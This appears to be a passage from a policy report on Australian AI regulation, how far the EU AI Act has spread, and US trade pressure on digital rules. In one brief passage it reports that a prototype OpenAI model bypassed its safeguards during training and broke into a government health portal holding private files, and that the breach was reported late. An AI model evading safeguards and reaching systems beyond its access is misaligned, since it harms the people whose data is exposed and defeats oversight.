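Almost a year later, in August 2025, the government had still not chosen how to regulate. It was preparing to do so, possibly through an AI Act that would ban the riskiest uses, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. Tim Ayres had by then replaced Ed Husic, the minister who launched the proposals.

That month the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an interim report, recommended that the government stop. The Commission is the government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

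1. AI will probably raise Australian productivity by a significant amount, although the size of the gain is uncertain.
2. Unnecessarily burdensome rules could discourage innovation and forfeit part of that gain.
3. Governments should therefore use existing laws to limit harm, and review those laws for gaps.
4. Where they find a gap, they should first try to fill it with technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tool a company used.
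5. They should write rules specifically for AI only as a "last resort", in the words quoted in Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*.

This meant pausing the guardrails. According to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, the government should use them only for harms that neither existing law nor a new technology-neutral rule could address.

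The order of preference makes sense for many harms. If a landlord unlawfully rejects a tenant because of race, the tenant needs a remedy whether the landlord used an AI system or a spreadsheet. The order makes less sense for duties on developers. The industry department had already reported that many Australian laws apply to the business using an AI system and take effect only after someone has suffered harm. A technology-neutral law could require every maker of decision software to test it before sale, but that would burden more companies than the guardrails would have.

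The Commission's final report also cited economic research on the GDPR, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*. The research found that the GDPR had been costly to implement, dampened economic activity and reduced innovation. Neither the Brazilian hearings nor the Canadian amendments had cited the measured results of a European law.

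But the GDPR applies to personal data throughout the economy, while the guardrails would have covered only high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The comparison is fair for the cost of documentation and assessments, which both require, but much less useful for estimating an effect on the whole economy. Studies of output and investment also measure little of the value of better privacy. The final report endorsed the government's National AI Plan, so it came too late to influence the Plan, though the interim report could have.

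### What the A$116 billion measures

The most quoted number in the debate was A$116 billion, the Commission's estimate of how much AI could add to Australia's economy over the next decade. The estimate does not compare Australia's output with and without the guardrails, so it does not show how much they would cost.

The Commission's estimate starts with multifactor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Mallesons reports that the Commission thought AI would probably raise this by more than 2.3 per cent over ten years. Information Age gives the corresponding rise in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, as 4.3 per cent. The second figure is larger because more productive businesses tend to invest in more equipment, which raises output per hour further. In a standard growth model, the long-run gain in labour productivity equals the multifactor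 gain divided by labour's share of national income. If that share is about 54 per cent, a multifactor gain of 2.3 per cent gives a labour productivity gain of 4.3 per cent.

Australia's economy produces about A$2.7 trillion a year, and 4.3 per cent of that is about A$116 billion. The figure therefore looks like the extra output in a single year once the full gain is reached, although news reports could suggest a ten-year total.

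Estimating the cost of regulation from this figure requires knowing how much of the gain the guardrails would prevent. Preventing a tenth of it would cost A$11.6 billion a year by the end of the decade, and preventing a hundredth would cost about A$1.2 billion. The guardrails could even increase the gain. The industry department believed that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI and that guardrails would speed it up, but it offered no measurement of that effect either.

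The size of the expected economic gain does little to settle whether to adopt the guardrails. The department's own paper cited an estimate by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia that generative AI alone could contribute A$45 billion to A$115 billion, but still argued for the guardrails. The upper end is almost the same as the Commission's figure, though the two estimates cover different things.

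The gain is also disputed. *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025), a reply from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu has made much less optimistic predictions. The Productivity Commission itself described the full effects as "still uncertain". If the gain were smaller, regulation would put less at risk, but the guardrails might also have less harm to prevent if the smaller gain meant that fewer businesses used AI.

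### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which replaced the guardrails with a commitment to build on existing law. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quotes the Plan's statement that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) reports that Ayres and the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said the same in a statement that day.

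The new element was the AI Safety Institute, a type of body that several countries had already set up. The government promised it A$29.9 million and said it would start in early 2026. According to *Keep Australians safe*, the Plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the institute would test and monitor AI systems, share its findings, and advise ministers and existing regulators. It would also help regulators make sure AI companies obeyed Australian law, but the government did not give it new rules to enforce.

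The institute could discover that a hiring tool was biased and tell the regulator responsible for discrimination law. This would help, because a regulator with few technical staff might never find the bias itself. But if no existing law required the developer to test the tool, the institute's finding would not create that duty.

### The critics and the government's answer

Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the Plan's decision on guardrails a "major reversal". Kimberlee Weatherall was one of the experts behind the original proposals, so she was well placed to judge but also had a stake in them. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), a notice from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, lists her among four members of the AI Expert Group who had links to the centre. The government also abandoned its plan for a permanent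 AI advisory body to follow that temporary group. The new institute can give expert advice, but it is part of the industry department, whose minister is also responsible for attracting AI investment.

The strongest evidence for the critics came from the government's own work. In 2024, the industry department found the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many laws are written as if a human made the decision. People may not know that a system assessed them, and those who do may be unable to prove that it caused the harm. The department also warned that leaving each regulator to act alone was already producing gaps and inconsistent protection. The Plan relies on existing law, which will not fix these problems unless ministers also close the gaps.

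Critics could also appeal to public opinion. When he launched the proposals, Husic said that "Australians want stronger protections on AI" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The proposals paper cited a University of Queensland survey as evidence that Australians expected the government to keep AI safe. Most submitters to the 2023 consultation said voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. This is good evidence of demand for some kind of regulation, but it does not show that the public wanted these ten guardrails or knew what they would cost.

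The government replied that existing law was already robust and that a balance was needed. When ministers announced the institute in November 2025, they said they were "calibrating" their approach and stressed the investment and productivity that AI could bring (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the economic argument more directly in July 2026, saying that Australia could lose investment altogether if it tried to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" (quoted in Capital Brief, *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*).

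This objection would be fair against a proposal to regulate all AI, but the 2024 proposals left out low-risk uses such as planning parcel deliveries and managing traffic. The objection applies better to their treatment of general-purpose models, because the proposals covered all such models.

### Whether declining to legislate was learning

The department's case for mandatory guardrails had rested largely on compatibility with foreign rules. By December 2025 Australia had reason to reconsider, because Canada's bill had lapsed, President Trump had revoked the American order and the European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

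If ministers had reasoned this way, they would have been learning from how the laws were made and put into practice, rather than from the laws' effects. But in their published explanations, they relied on the strength of Australian law and the economic promise of AI. The Productivity Commission did use results from a foreign law, the GDPR. But it called for the pause in August 2025, three months before the European Commission proposed its delay, so the delay cannot explain that advice. The delay might have made the advice easier to accept in December.

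Some academics later offered a different justification in a commentary that ADM+S published in July 2026. It cited Japan's voluntary guidance and concluded that Australia's avoidance of hard regulation "appears to align with international trends". Avoiding regulation just because other countries do would still be copying them.

A government that waits for evidence should be able to say what would end the wait. The Productivity Commission came fairly close to doing so when it called for a review of gaps in existing law and set two conditions for using the guardrails. A harm that met both conditions would have been a reason to restart the work. However, the conditions were domestic and did not depend on how the European rules performed.

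The 2024 proposals named one foreign development to monitor, the EU's approach to liability for AI. The European Commission abandoned its AI liability directive in 2025, but Australian ministers did not give this as a reason for their decision.

The Plan loosened the Commission's conditional pause. The institute's job description includes helping laws "keep pace" with technological change, but doesn't tie that task to a date, level of harm or foreign result. The institute's monitoring of risks might well give ministers a reason to legislate, but they could decide for themselves whether the reason was good enough. The institute was also slow to start. On 22 July, more than seven months after the Plan, Fraser (2026) described the appointment of its general manager as recent.

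A formal review did follow. By August 2026 a committee had been asked to examine whether existing laws were adequate, including those on copyright, consumer protection and deepfakes, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Its deadline was 30 November 2026. The review was closer to the one the Commission had wanted, though much of its remit concerned productivity, skills and barriers to using AI. The government changed its policy twice before the deadline.

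### Data centres first, then frontier models

The first change came on 15 July 2026, when Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* calls this a significant shift from a policy based on voluntary guidance and existing law. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* contrasts the standards with the EU-style AI Act that the government dropped the year before.

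The new standards dealt mostly with a different problem, the power and water used by large data centres. These centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. The government also promised that artists would keep control over whether companies trained AI on their work. It created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and expected to legislate in early 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*.

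In the speech, the Prime Minister of Australia argued for acting early. AI companies need land and energy, which Australia has, but the government would lose bargaining power over terms once the companies had built their data centres. This is a good argument against waiting, but it applies much less to hiring software, which a company can sell in Australia without building anything there.

The following week, six ministers set out further plans in the Attorney-General's Department document *AI Consumer safety priorities*. According to Fraser, the plans included a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, workplace safety, and rules for automated decisions by government. The last two concern problems that the guardrails would have covered, but would handle them through separate laws, much as the Productivity Commission had recommended.

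The second change followed a security breach. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and broke into a government portal for health statistics, reaching a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government ordered a rapid review that month.

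On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place from development onwards, and quickly report incidents to the government. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties, and that the review had asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and disclose their safety and security frameworks.

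The 2024 guardrails might not have prevented the breach or revealed it sooner. They would have required developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities before release, but this model was still in training. Developers would also have had to disclose their largest training runs to the government, and businesses using a system would have had to report incidents to its developer, but none of the ten guardrails required a developer to report a breach to the government. The November plan is stronger on this point because it was written after a breach had gone unreported for about three months.

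California and the EU already required incident reporting, so Albanese was wrong to call Australia "a first mover in this space" on that point. His claim may be stronger for compulsory independent evaluation, which Illinois's audit rules do not require until 2028. The immediate cause of the policy was an incident in Australia, and its content resembles the newer American state laws more than the high-risk chapter of the EU's AI Act.

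The new regulator would not restore most of what the government dropped in 2025. An employer using a biased CV scanner would have no new duties under the November plan, and neither would the scanner's developer unless it also built frontier models. Xinhua's report gives no date for the legislation.

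## How far the EU AI Act has spread in law and company practice

By December 2026, South Korea was the only one of the four countries with a general AI law in force, and that law leaves out much of what makes the EU's AI Act strict. Some experts had expected the Act to spread further. Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed forecast in August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. They thought both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of it, and their forecast was specific enough to check against what happened.

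They described how EU rules can enter foreign law through companies, as well as through imitation of the EU text, promotion in international bodies and trade conditions. Once a company follows EU rules everywhere, complying with a similar law at home costs it little extra, so its government meets less resistance to passing one.

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast for companies on the cost of keeping a separate version for Europe. Some rules require a change early in development, such as building in a record of what the system does, so a company that wants a different version for other markets must maintain two systems. Other rules affect only the last step, such as a notice on the screen, which a company can switch off abroad at almost no cost. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply several of the requirements for high-risk systems outside the EU, including those on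 risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They thought this most likely for products such as medical devices, some legal software and some tools for managing workers. The estimate they used put high-risk products at only 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that the Act would affect many systems abroad and inspire similar laws, but would not set global standards through the European market's influence alone.

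### Countries sorted by what their rules require

Many governments now describe their AI policy as risk-based, which makes the Act look more influential than it is. A stricter test is whether companies are legally required to follow the policy. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) applied something close to this test to the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, using rules published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

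The mapping has limits as a measure of the Act's influence. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also looked for rules relevant to general-purpose AI, and a country with strict rules only for hiring software could appear almost empty. With those limits in mind, and with other sources added, countries outside the EU fall roughly into these groups:

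| What a company faces | Countries |
|---|---|
| A general AI law with binding duties, in force | South Korea, Vietnam |
| The AI Act itself, once adopted into national law | Norway |
| A bill with binding duties that had not passed by mid-2026 | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria |
| A general AI law without penalties | Japan |
| AI laws that echo the EU's, with weak oversight | Peru |
| Mainly existing laws and guidance | United Kingdom, Switzerland, Singapore, New Zealand |

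Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Norway's adoption of the EU AI Act, by contrast, follows from its membership in the European Economic Area, whose members adopt most EU single-market law. Its adoption is therefore little evidence of whether Norwegian officials admire the rules.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 shows why a count of AI laws can mislead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*, the Act has no risk levels, bans or fines. Companies must cooperate with the government, which can publicly name those that misbehave. Schwab and colleagues found that Japan had general provisions on all four subjects they studied but no binding law on any. They found the same for Kenya, although its 2026 bill would put mandatory duties on developers.

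Britain and Switzerland are the hardest cases to reconcile with the forecast that the EU's close trading partners would follow it, because neither has adopted a law like the AI Act. Britain leaves much of the work of assessing AI risks to public bodies. Schwab and colleagues counted ten British provisions under which public authorities assess these risks themselves, more than they found in any other jurisdiction. Switzerland plans targeted changes to its existing laws and wants them to be compatible with EU law.

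Siegmann and Anderljung argued that a law incompatible with the Act would hinder trade. That gives a government that has decided to legislate a reason to keep its law compatible, but it gives other governments little reason to pass one. A country with no AI law has nothing that conflicts with the Act, and its exporters have to follow the European rules only for their European customers. The Swiss position fits this reasoning well.

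Two other predictions by Siegmann and Anderljung were no more accurate. They thought China more likely than the United States to adopt rules inspired by the EU. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, reports that China has largely gone its own way, while Colorado passed an AI law that American lawyers describe as influenced by the European approach. Colorado later narrowed it. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because American law would not be stricter than the EU's. They were right that Congress would not pass a stricter law, yet South Korea chose the same compute threshold as President Biden's order, and Australia's plan of November 2026 resembles American state laws. Strictness matters when companies spread a rule, because only by following a strict rule can they also satisfy the looser ones, but a government looking for a model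 to copy can just as easily prefer a light one.

### Why few governments followed

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, concluded in 2025 that the Act was inspiring few other countries. Bologa named Canada and Brazil as the closest followers among major economies. Canada's bill had already lapsed, so even fewer countries were following the Act than Bologa suggested.

Bologa gives several reasons. The Act combines product checks, tests for basic rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which makes it hard for a foreign regulator to copy. The EU also legislated before international bodies had finished their work on AI. And the Act makes companies pay for compliance before they sell anything, whereas Britain and Japan let them release a product and then monitor the results. Bologa overstates this last point by writing that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch any code.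 Most AI products carry no such duty, and a company that makes a hiring tool can assess the tool without an outside auditor.

The conclusion may weaken over time. Privacy laws took decades to spread, and Vietnam passed its AI law after Bologa wrote. The bills in Kenya and Nigeria contain some of the most demanding duties for developers that Schwab and colleagues found, but bills are weaker evidence of spread than laws because they may not pass. Brazil's AI bill has been in Congress since 2023, and South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

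Bologa also suggested that one widely publicized failure could lead politicians to draw on the EU AI Act. Australia's response to the OpenAI breach of June 2026 does not fit this, since its planned rules are closer to California's than to the EU's high-risk chapter. But that is only one case, and it involved a frontier model. A scandal over hiring software might still lead a government to draw on the EU Act.

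Almada divides the obstacles into friction and resistance. Friction includes a shortage of the legal and technical experts needed to apply the Act's rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports similar concerns among critics who think EU-style laws may not suit poorer countries' economies, social norms or capacity to enforce them.

A shortage of experts can also encourage copying, because a small ministry saves work by borrowing a finished text. The same shortage can then make the law hard to enforce. Peru may be an example. Bologa counted two Peruvian AI laws that echo the European model and 17 further bills, but reported that analysts doubted Peru had the oversight to make them work. Schwab and colleagues found Peruvian provisions on only one of their four subjects (prohibitions and monitoring). A shortage of experts may therefore produce laws that look European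 and change little, but would still be counted as a success for the EU in a simple tally.

Almada uses "resistance" to mean deliberate opposition from governments that want home-grown rules or from companies that find the European ones too cumbersome. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to help bring the European rules into other countries' law, and company resistance undermines that route. In Brazil and Canada, companies pressed for lighter duties. Most had not yet paid to comply with the high-risk rules in Europe, so they had no compliance costs that they wanted domestic rivals to share. Their position could change after December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply.

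### Similar laws with a common source

Two laws can match closely because both drafters used a third text. The definition of AI is the clearest example. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software built with listed techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods, and the Future of Privacy Forum's table still gives that version. The final Act dropped the list and adopted an approach agreed at the OECD, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Canada's amended bill also followed the OECD, so a researcher who compared only the Canadian and European texts could easily conclude that one had copied the other.

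A second common source is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with a wider membership. Schwab and colleagues describe the convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system and includes a framework for managing risks and impacts. Eleven states outside the Council helped negotiate it, five of them in Latin America. Switzerland intends to implement the convention through its existing laws, so future Swiss rules may resemble the AI Act without being based on it.

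Almada mentions a looser common source, risk regulation in general. Legislators who regulate AI by risk take on the assumptions and tools of that approach, which the American law professor Margot Kaminski calls "policy baggage". Two governments could therefore both adopt risk levels and impact assessments without having read each other's AI bills.

However, a common source does not always rule out European influence. The EU took part in negotiating the convention and, according to *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024), tried to model it on the AI Act. A country that follows the treaty may therefore be following the EU indirectly, which is the international route in Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast.

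Details that appear in only one possible source are better evidence of borrowing than general resemblance. Brazil's bill bans social scoring only by public authorities, as the Commission's 2021 draft did, and neither the OECD definition nor the convention can explain that match. South Korea's statute defines AI as a system that simulates human perception, reasoning and learning, which is neither the OECD's wording nor the EU's. Its drafters took the idea of a general law from Europe but not the EU law's central definition. This kind of evidence can establish where a provision came from, but not that the drafters had asked whether it worked.

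Crum expects borrowing to run in several directions when regulators experiment and watch one another. The EU took its definition of AI from an international body, and South Korea's ministry drew on European, American and Korean material for its guide to high-impact duties. Crum also cites a declaration from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which repeated many of the Act's concerns without referring to the Act as a major inspiration. China and all the EU's members signed it, but Britain and the United States declined.

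Crum adds a reason to doubt that AI regulation will follow the same path as privacy law. AI companies cannot easily persuade customers that their own products are safe, so they may welcome some regulation because it would help customers trust them. Governments would then have less need for the EU's market power to get companies to accept regulation, and would be freer to choose their own rules.

Crum says regulators monitor a law's results as well as its text, but in the four country cases, officials read the European law closely and seldom referred to anything it had achieved. The theory is also hard to refute, since Crum allows for governments converging on effective rules and for them staying apart where their circumstances differ. A fairer test will be possible once the EU's high-risk duties have been in force for a year or two. If governments elsewhere then revise their rules in response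 to the results, they will be behaving as Crum describes.

### What a copied law would carry with it

Almada and Radu ask instead whether the spread of the Act would be a good thing. The EU can legislate only in areas where its member states have given it power, and protecting basic rights is not in itself one of them. The drafters therefore based the Act mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market and used the methods of product safety law. A country without this constitutional limit could write its rules around people's rights from the start. If it copies the Act, it adopts a design that the EU chose partly because it lacked a better legal basis.

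Product safety law calculates risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that may injure its operator. But suppose a hiring tool slightly lowers the scores of applicants with career gaps. Each applicant loses at most one interview, so the calculated risk is small. If most employers in a city use the same tool, some people will be turned down everywhere, and no employer will see this in its own assessment. Almada and Radu argue that the Act's method can miss such cumulative harms, as well as harms to rights that cannot be quantified. They also object that private standards bodies and companies will decide much of what the rules mean in practice.

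Their argument is strongest against a country that copies the Act and adds nothing. Brazil's senators combined European risk levels with rights to challenge a decision and to ask for human review, which they took largely from Brazilian law. The final Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. For many countries, the realistic alternative to a law like the EU's is voluntary guidance, which protects applicants less than an imperfect product check.

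South Korea's law partly supports the argument. It requires companies to manage risks but lets them choose whether to assess effects on basic rights, and job applicants fall outside the group it mainly protects. The ministry's own choices explain much of this, but a government can evidently adopt the risk management rules without most of the rights protections.

### How many companies cite the Act

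*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which the Thomson Reuters Foundation produced with UNESCO, examined what 2,972 companies disclose about AI. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47 per cent had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's Euronews report on the research, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. This figure is the one most often used as evidence of a Brussels effect among companies.

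Only 13 per cent of the companies said they followed any formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those named the AI Act. That makes about 205 companies, or 7 per cent of the sample, of which about 96, or 47 per cent, were outside the EU. Only 676 companies in the sample were in Europe excluding Britain, and some of those were Swiss or Norwegian, so at least 77 per cent of the sample was outside the EU. If location made no difference, at least 77 per cent of the companies that named the Act would also have been outside the EU, instead of 47 per cent.

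The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how common citation was in each region:

| Headquarters | Companies in the sample | Companies citing the Act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | At most 676 | About 109 | At least 16% |
| Outside the EU | At least 2,296 | About 96 | At most 4% |
| North America | 600 | About 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 1,279 | About 27 | 2% |

An EU company was therefore at least roughly four times as likely to cite the Act as one based elsewhere. The Foundation fairly describes the effect as "not yet broad-based". It is concentrated in technology, and one in five American IT companies in the sample cited the Act. Companies that named a framework cited the Act far more often than rival frameworks, and only 12 per cent of them cited the voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

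The research method probably missed some companies that complied without saying so publicly. A language model recorded only explicit statements in public documents, so these companies would appear only if they corrected or added to their entries, as all companies could. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. However, the Foundation favoured large companies and let investors nominate others, so the share among ordinary businesses is likely to be lower.

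Non-EU companies that cite the Act may do so because it applies to them. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but being based outside the EU does not by itself exempt a company. The Act covers any provider whose AI reaches users in the EU, as Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* when complaining of the burden on American firms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives the example of a foreign employer that uses AI to screen candidates living in the EU.

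Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this extraterritorial reach and other countries' imitation of the law as separate Brussels effects. The distinction matters for middle powers because an American company that obeys EU law for its European customers helps an Australian applicant only if it applies the same safeguards in Australia. The Foundation's percentages do not separate companies that do so from those that don't.

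### Whether companies changed their products

The Foundation found much less evidence of practical controls than of companies citing the Act in their annual reports, which takes almost no effort. Only 12.4 per cent of all the companies reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees their AI systems, and 72 per cent reported no assessment of AI's impact. Hajdari reports that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

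Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU ones on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. This is not good evidence that the Act caused the difference, because foreign companies that mention a European law in their disclosures are likely to be large technology firms with European customers and big legal departments. Such firms might well have had these things without the Act.

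Nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction about companies, which concerned high-risk products. Until the high-risk duties apply, companies have no legally required European version of a product such as a hiring tool to sell elsewhere. Evidence about the rest of the Act is thin. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only faint traces of the Act in chatbot developers' privacy documents. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly, while the GDPR's vocabulary was still common. The Act requires most of its disclosures elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that its influence is low.

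Whether companies will apply the EU's rules abroad depends largely on whether they can split compliance by market. Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views. Christoph (2026) argues that compliance is easier to split for AI than it was for data processing. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and handled data, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI model can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork changes, so a company could give a German customer the full risk assessment and an Australian customer a short notice, at little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

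Both can be right, because they describe different parts of the Act. Much of what the Act requires for a hiring tool is documentation and procedure, which a company can limit to the EU. The rules for the most advanced models require developers to test and protect the model that everyone uses. According to Hajdari, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with elements of the Code. If a developer fixes a dangerous ability it found while testing for the EU, users in Seoul and São Paulo also benefit. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that European rules might spread abroad through such models, even though the proposal they were studying did not regulate them. This now looks like the most promising part of their forecast. It is hard to show that the EU caused the testing, because large developers had begun testing before its rules applied and California now requires them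 to publish their safety practices.

Labels on synthetic content raise the same difficulty. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would keep European labels on content outside the EU, because removing them might seem dishonest. But China has required labels since September 2025 and South Korea since January 2026, before the EU's transparency rules applied. A company that labels its images worldwide in December 2026 could be following any of the three laws.

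Some companies have instead kept Europe separate. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says that American firms responded to earlier digital rules by redesigning only their European services, but suggests that AI may prove too complicated to govern market by market. In *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, a survey by the app developers' lobby group ACT | The App Association, 60 per cent of EU and British firms said they had faced delays in accessing the most advanced models. The group campaigns against such regulation, and the AI Act does not apply to products sold only in Britain, so the survey cannot isolate the Act's effect, but it does suggest that suppliers are willing to treat Europe as a separate market.

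Frankenreiter's comparison of privacy policies offers a way to test whether companies extend the EU AI Act's safeguards to products sold elsewhere. A researcher could compare the same hiring tools in Germany and Australia, before and after December 2027, and record whether the Australian versions gained the logs, instructions and human controls that the German ones must have. The researcher would also need to include some tools whose makers sell nothing in the EU, because those makers might be improving their products for other reasons.

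## US trade pressure and competition for investment as rival explanations

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Canada ruled out another general AI bill, South Korea suspended fines under its AI law, Australia dropped its guardrails and Brazil's deputies postponed their vote. Meanwhile, the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. Governments that softened their AI policies to avoid tariffs or keep investors were responding to coercion or competition, regardless of what they had learned about regulation.

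US demands are fairly easy to trace because much of the campaign ran through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes its reasons for acting under that provision. Section 301 lets USTR impose tariffs when it finds a foreign practice unreasonable and harmful to American commerce, even if the practice breaks no international obligation. The provision became more important in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, then announced plans to investigate most major trading partners, with digital taxes and discrimination against American technology firms among the subjects, according to RegFollower (2026).

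### What Washington asked for

The most detailed record concerns Brazil. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) opened a trade investigation of the country on 15 July 2025. Its digital complaints were about secret court orders to remove posts, limits on sending personal data abroad, favourable treatment of Brazil's own electronic payment services, and a Supreme Court ruling that made social media companies liable for users' illegal posts. Other complaints ranged from ethanol tariffs to deforestation. The notice did not mention the AI bill, which Brazil's Senate had passed seven months earlier.

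The digital part of the case then narrowed. On 1 June 2026 USTR (2026) ruled against the court orders and the payment policies. It made no finding on the liability ruling or the data limits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's bulletin *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026). The Government of Brazil (2026) asked USTR not to act unilaterally, but on 15 July USTR (2026) imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods.

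Washington negotiated a broader bargain with South Korea. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (13 November 2025) sets a 15 per cent tariff on most Korean goods and records US$350 billion of Korean investment. Both governments promise that American companies will face neither discrimination nor "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services. The promise explicitly covers platform regulation and network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay for the traffic they send over Korean networks. The fact sheet mentions AI only as a field for investment and military cooperation. However, a chatbot is a digital service, so Washington could later invoke the promise against an AI law. ITIF points out that the promise is in a fact sheet, not a binding treaty.

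The US kept up the pressure after the deal. Trump threatened to raise the tariff to about 25 per cent, and Greer complained that South Korea had broken its commitments and introduced a new digital services bill, according to Bloomingbit's *USTR Chief Greer*. In April 2026 Greer told a congressional committee that USTR had potential Section 301 actions in draft and wanted "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026)). Greer cited France's decision not to go ahead with a higher digital tax as an example of an outcome. A threat can therefore succeed without any visible change in the law if it leads a government to drop a planned measure.

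US pressure on Canada succeeded most clearly over tax. Canada had planned a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, and two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada said it would withdraw the tax. This meets the usual requirements for showing coercion, since the stronger state, its demand and its threat are all on record, but the demand had nothing to do with AI law. American officials have also objected to Canada's streaming and online news laws since the Biden administration, according to Freezenet's *Online Streaming Act, Online News Act Called Out*.

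In its 2026 list of trade barriers, the US Trade Representative complained about Australia's streaming quotas, its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its rules on payments for news (de Silva, *US gripes over Aussie TV, social media and drug rules*). The American technology companies' lobby went further than the government, telling Trump that Australian AI regulation was an unfair barrier while he was preparing a second round of tariffs (SBS News, *Australian social media rules deemed 'digital trade barriers'*).

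The published demands and press accounts of them give this picture:

| Jurisdiction | Digital policies Washington objected to | AI policies it named |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Orders to remove posts, platform liability, data transfers, payment services | None |
| South Korea | Network fees, platform rules, limits on exporting location data | Public purchasing of AI chips and cloud services |
| Canada | Digital services tax, streaming and news laws | None |
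| Australia | Streaming quotas, under-16 social media ban, news payments | None |
| EU | Digital taxes, platform rules, data transfers | The AI Act |

USTR's entry on South Korea is about who can sell to the government. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), USTR complained that in May 2025 a ministry had accepted only Korean bidders for advanced chips and cloud services. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* treats the country's AI law as a routine matter of compliance. It advises exporters on labels and local representatives, and contrasts the law with the "more prescriptive EU model".

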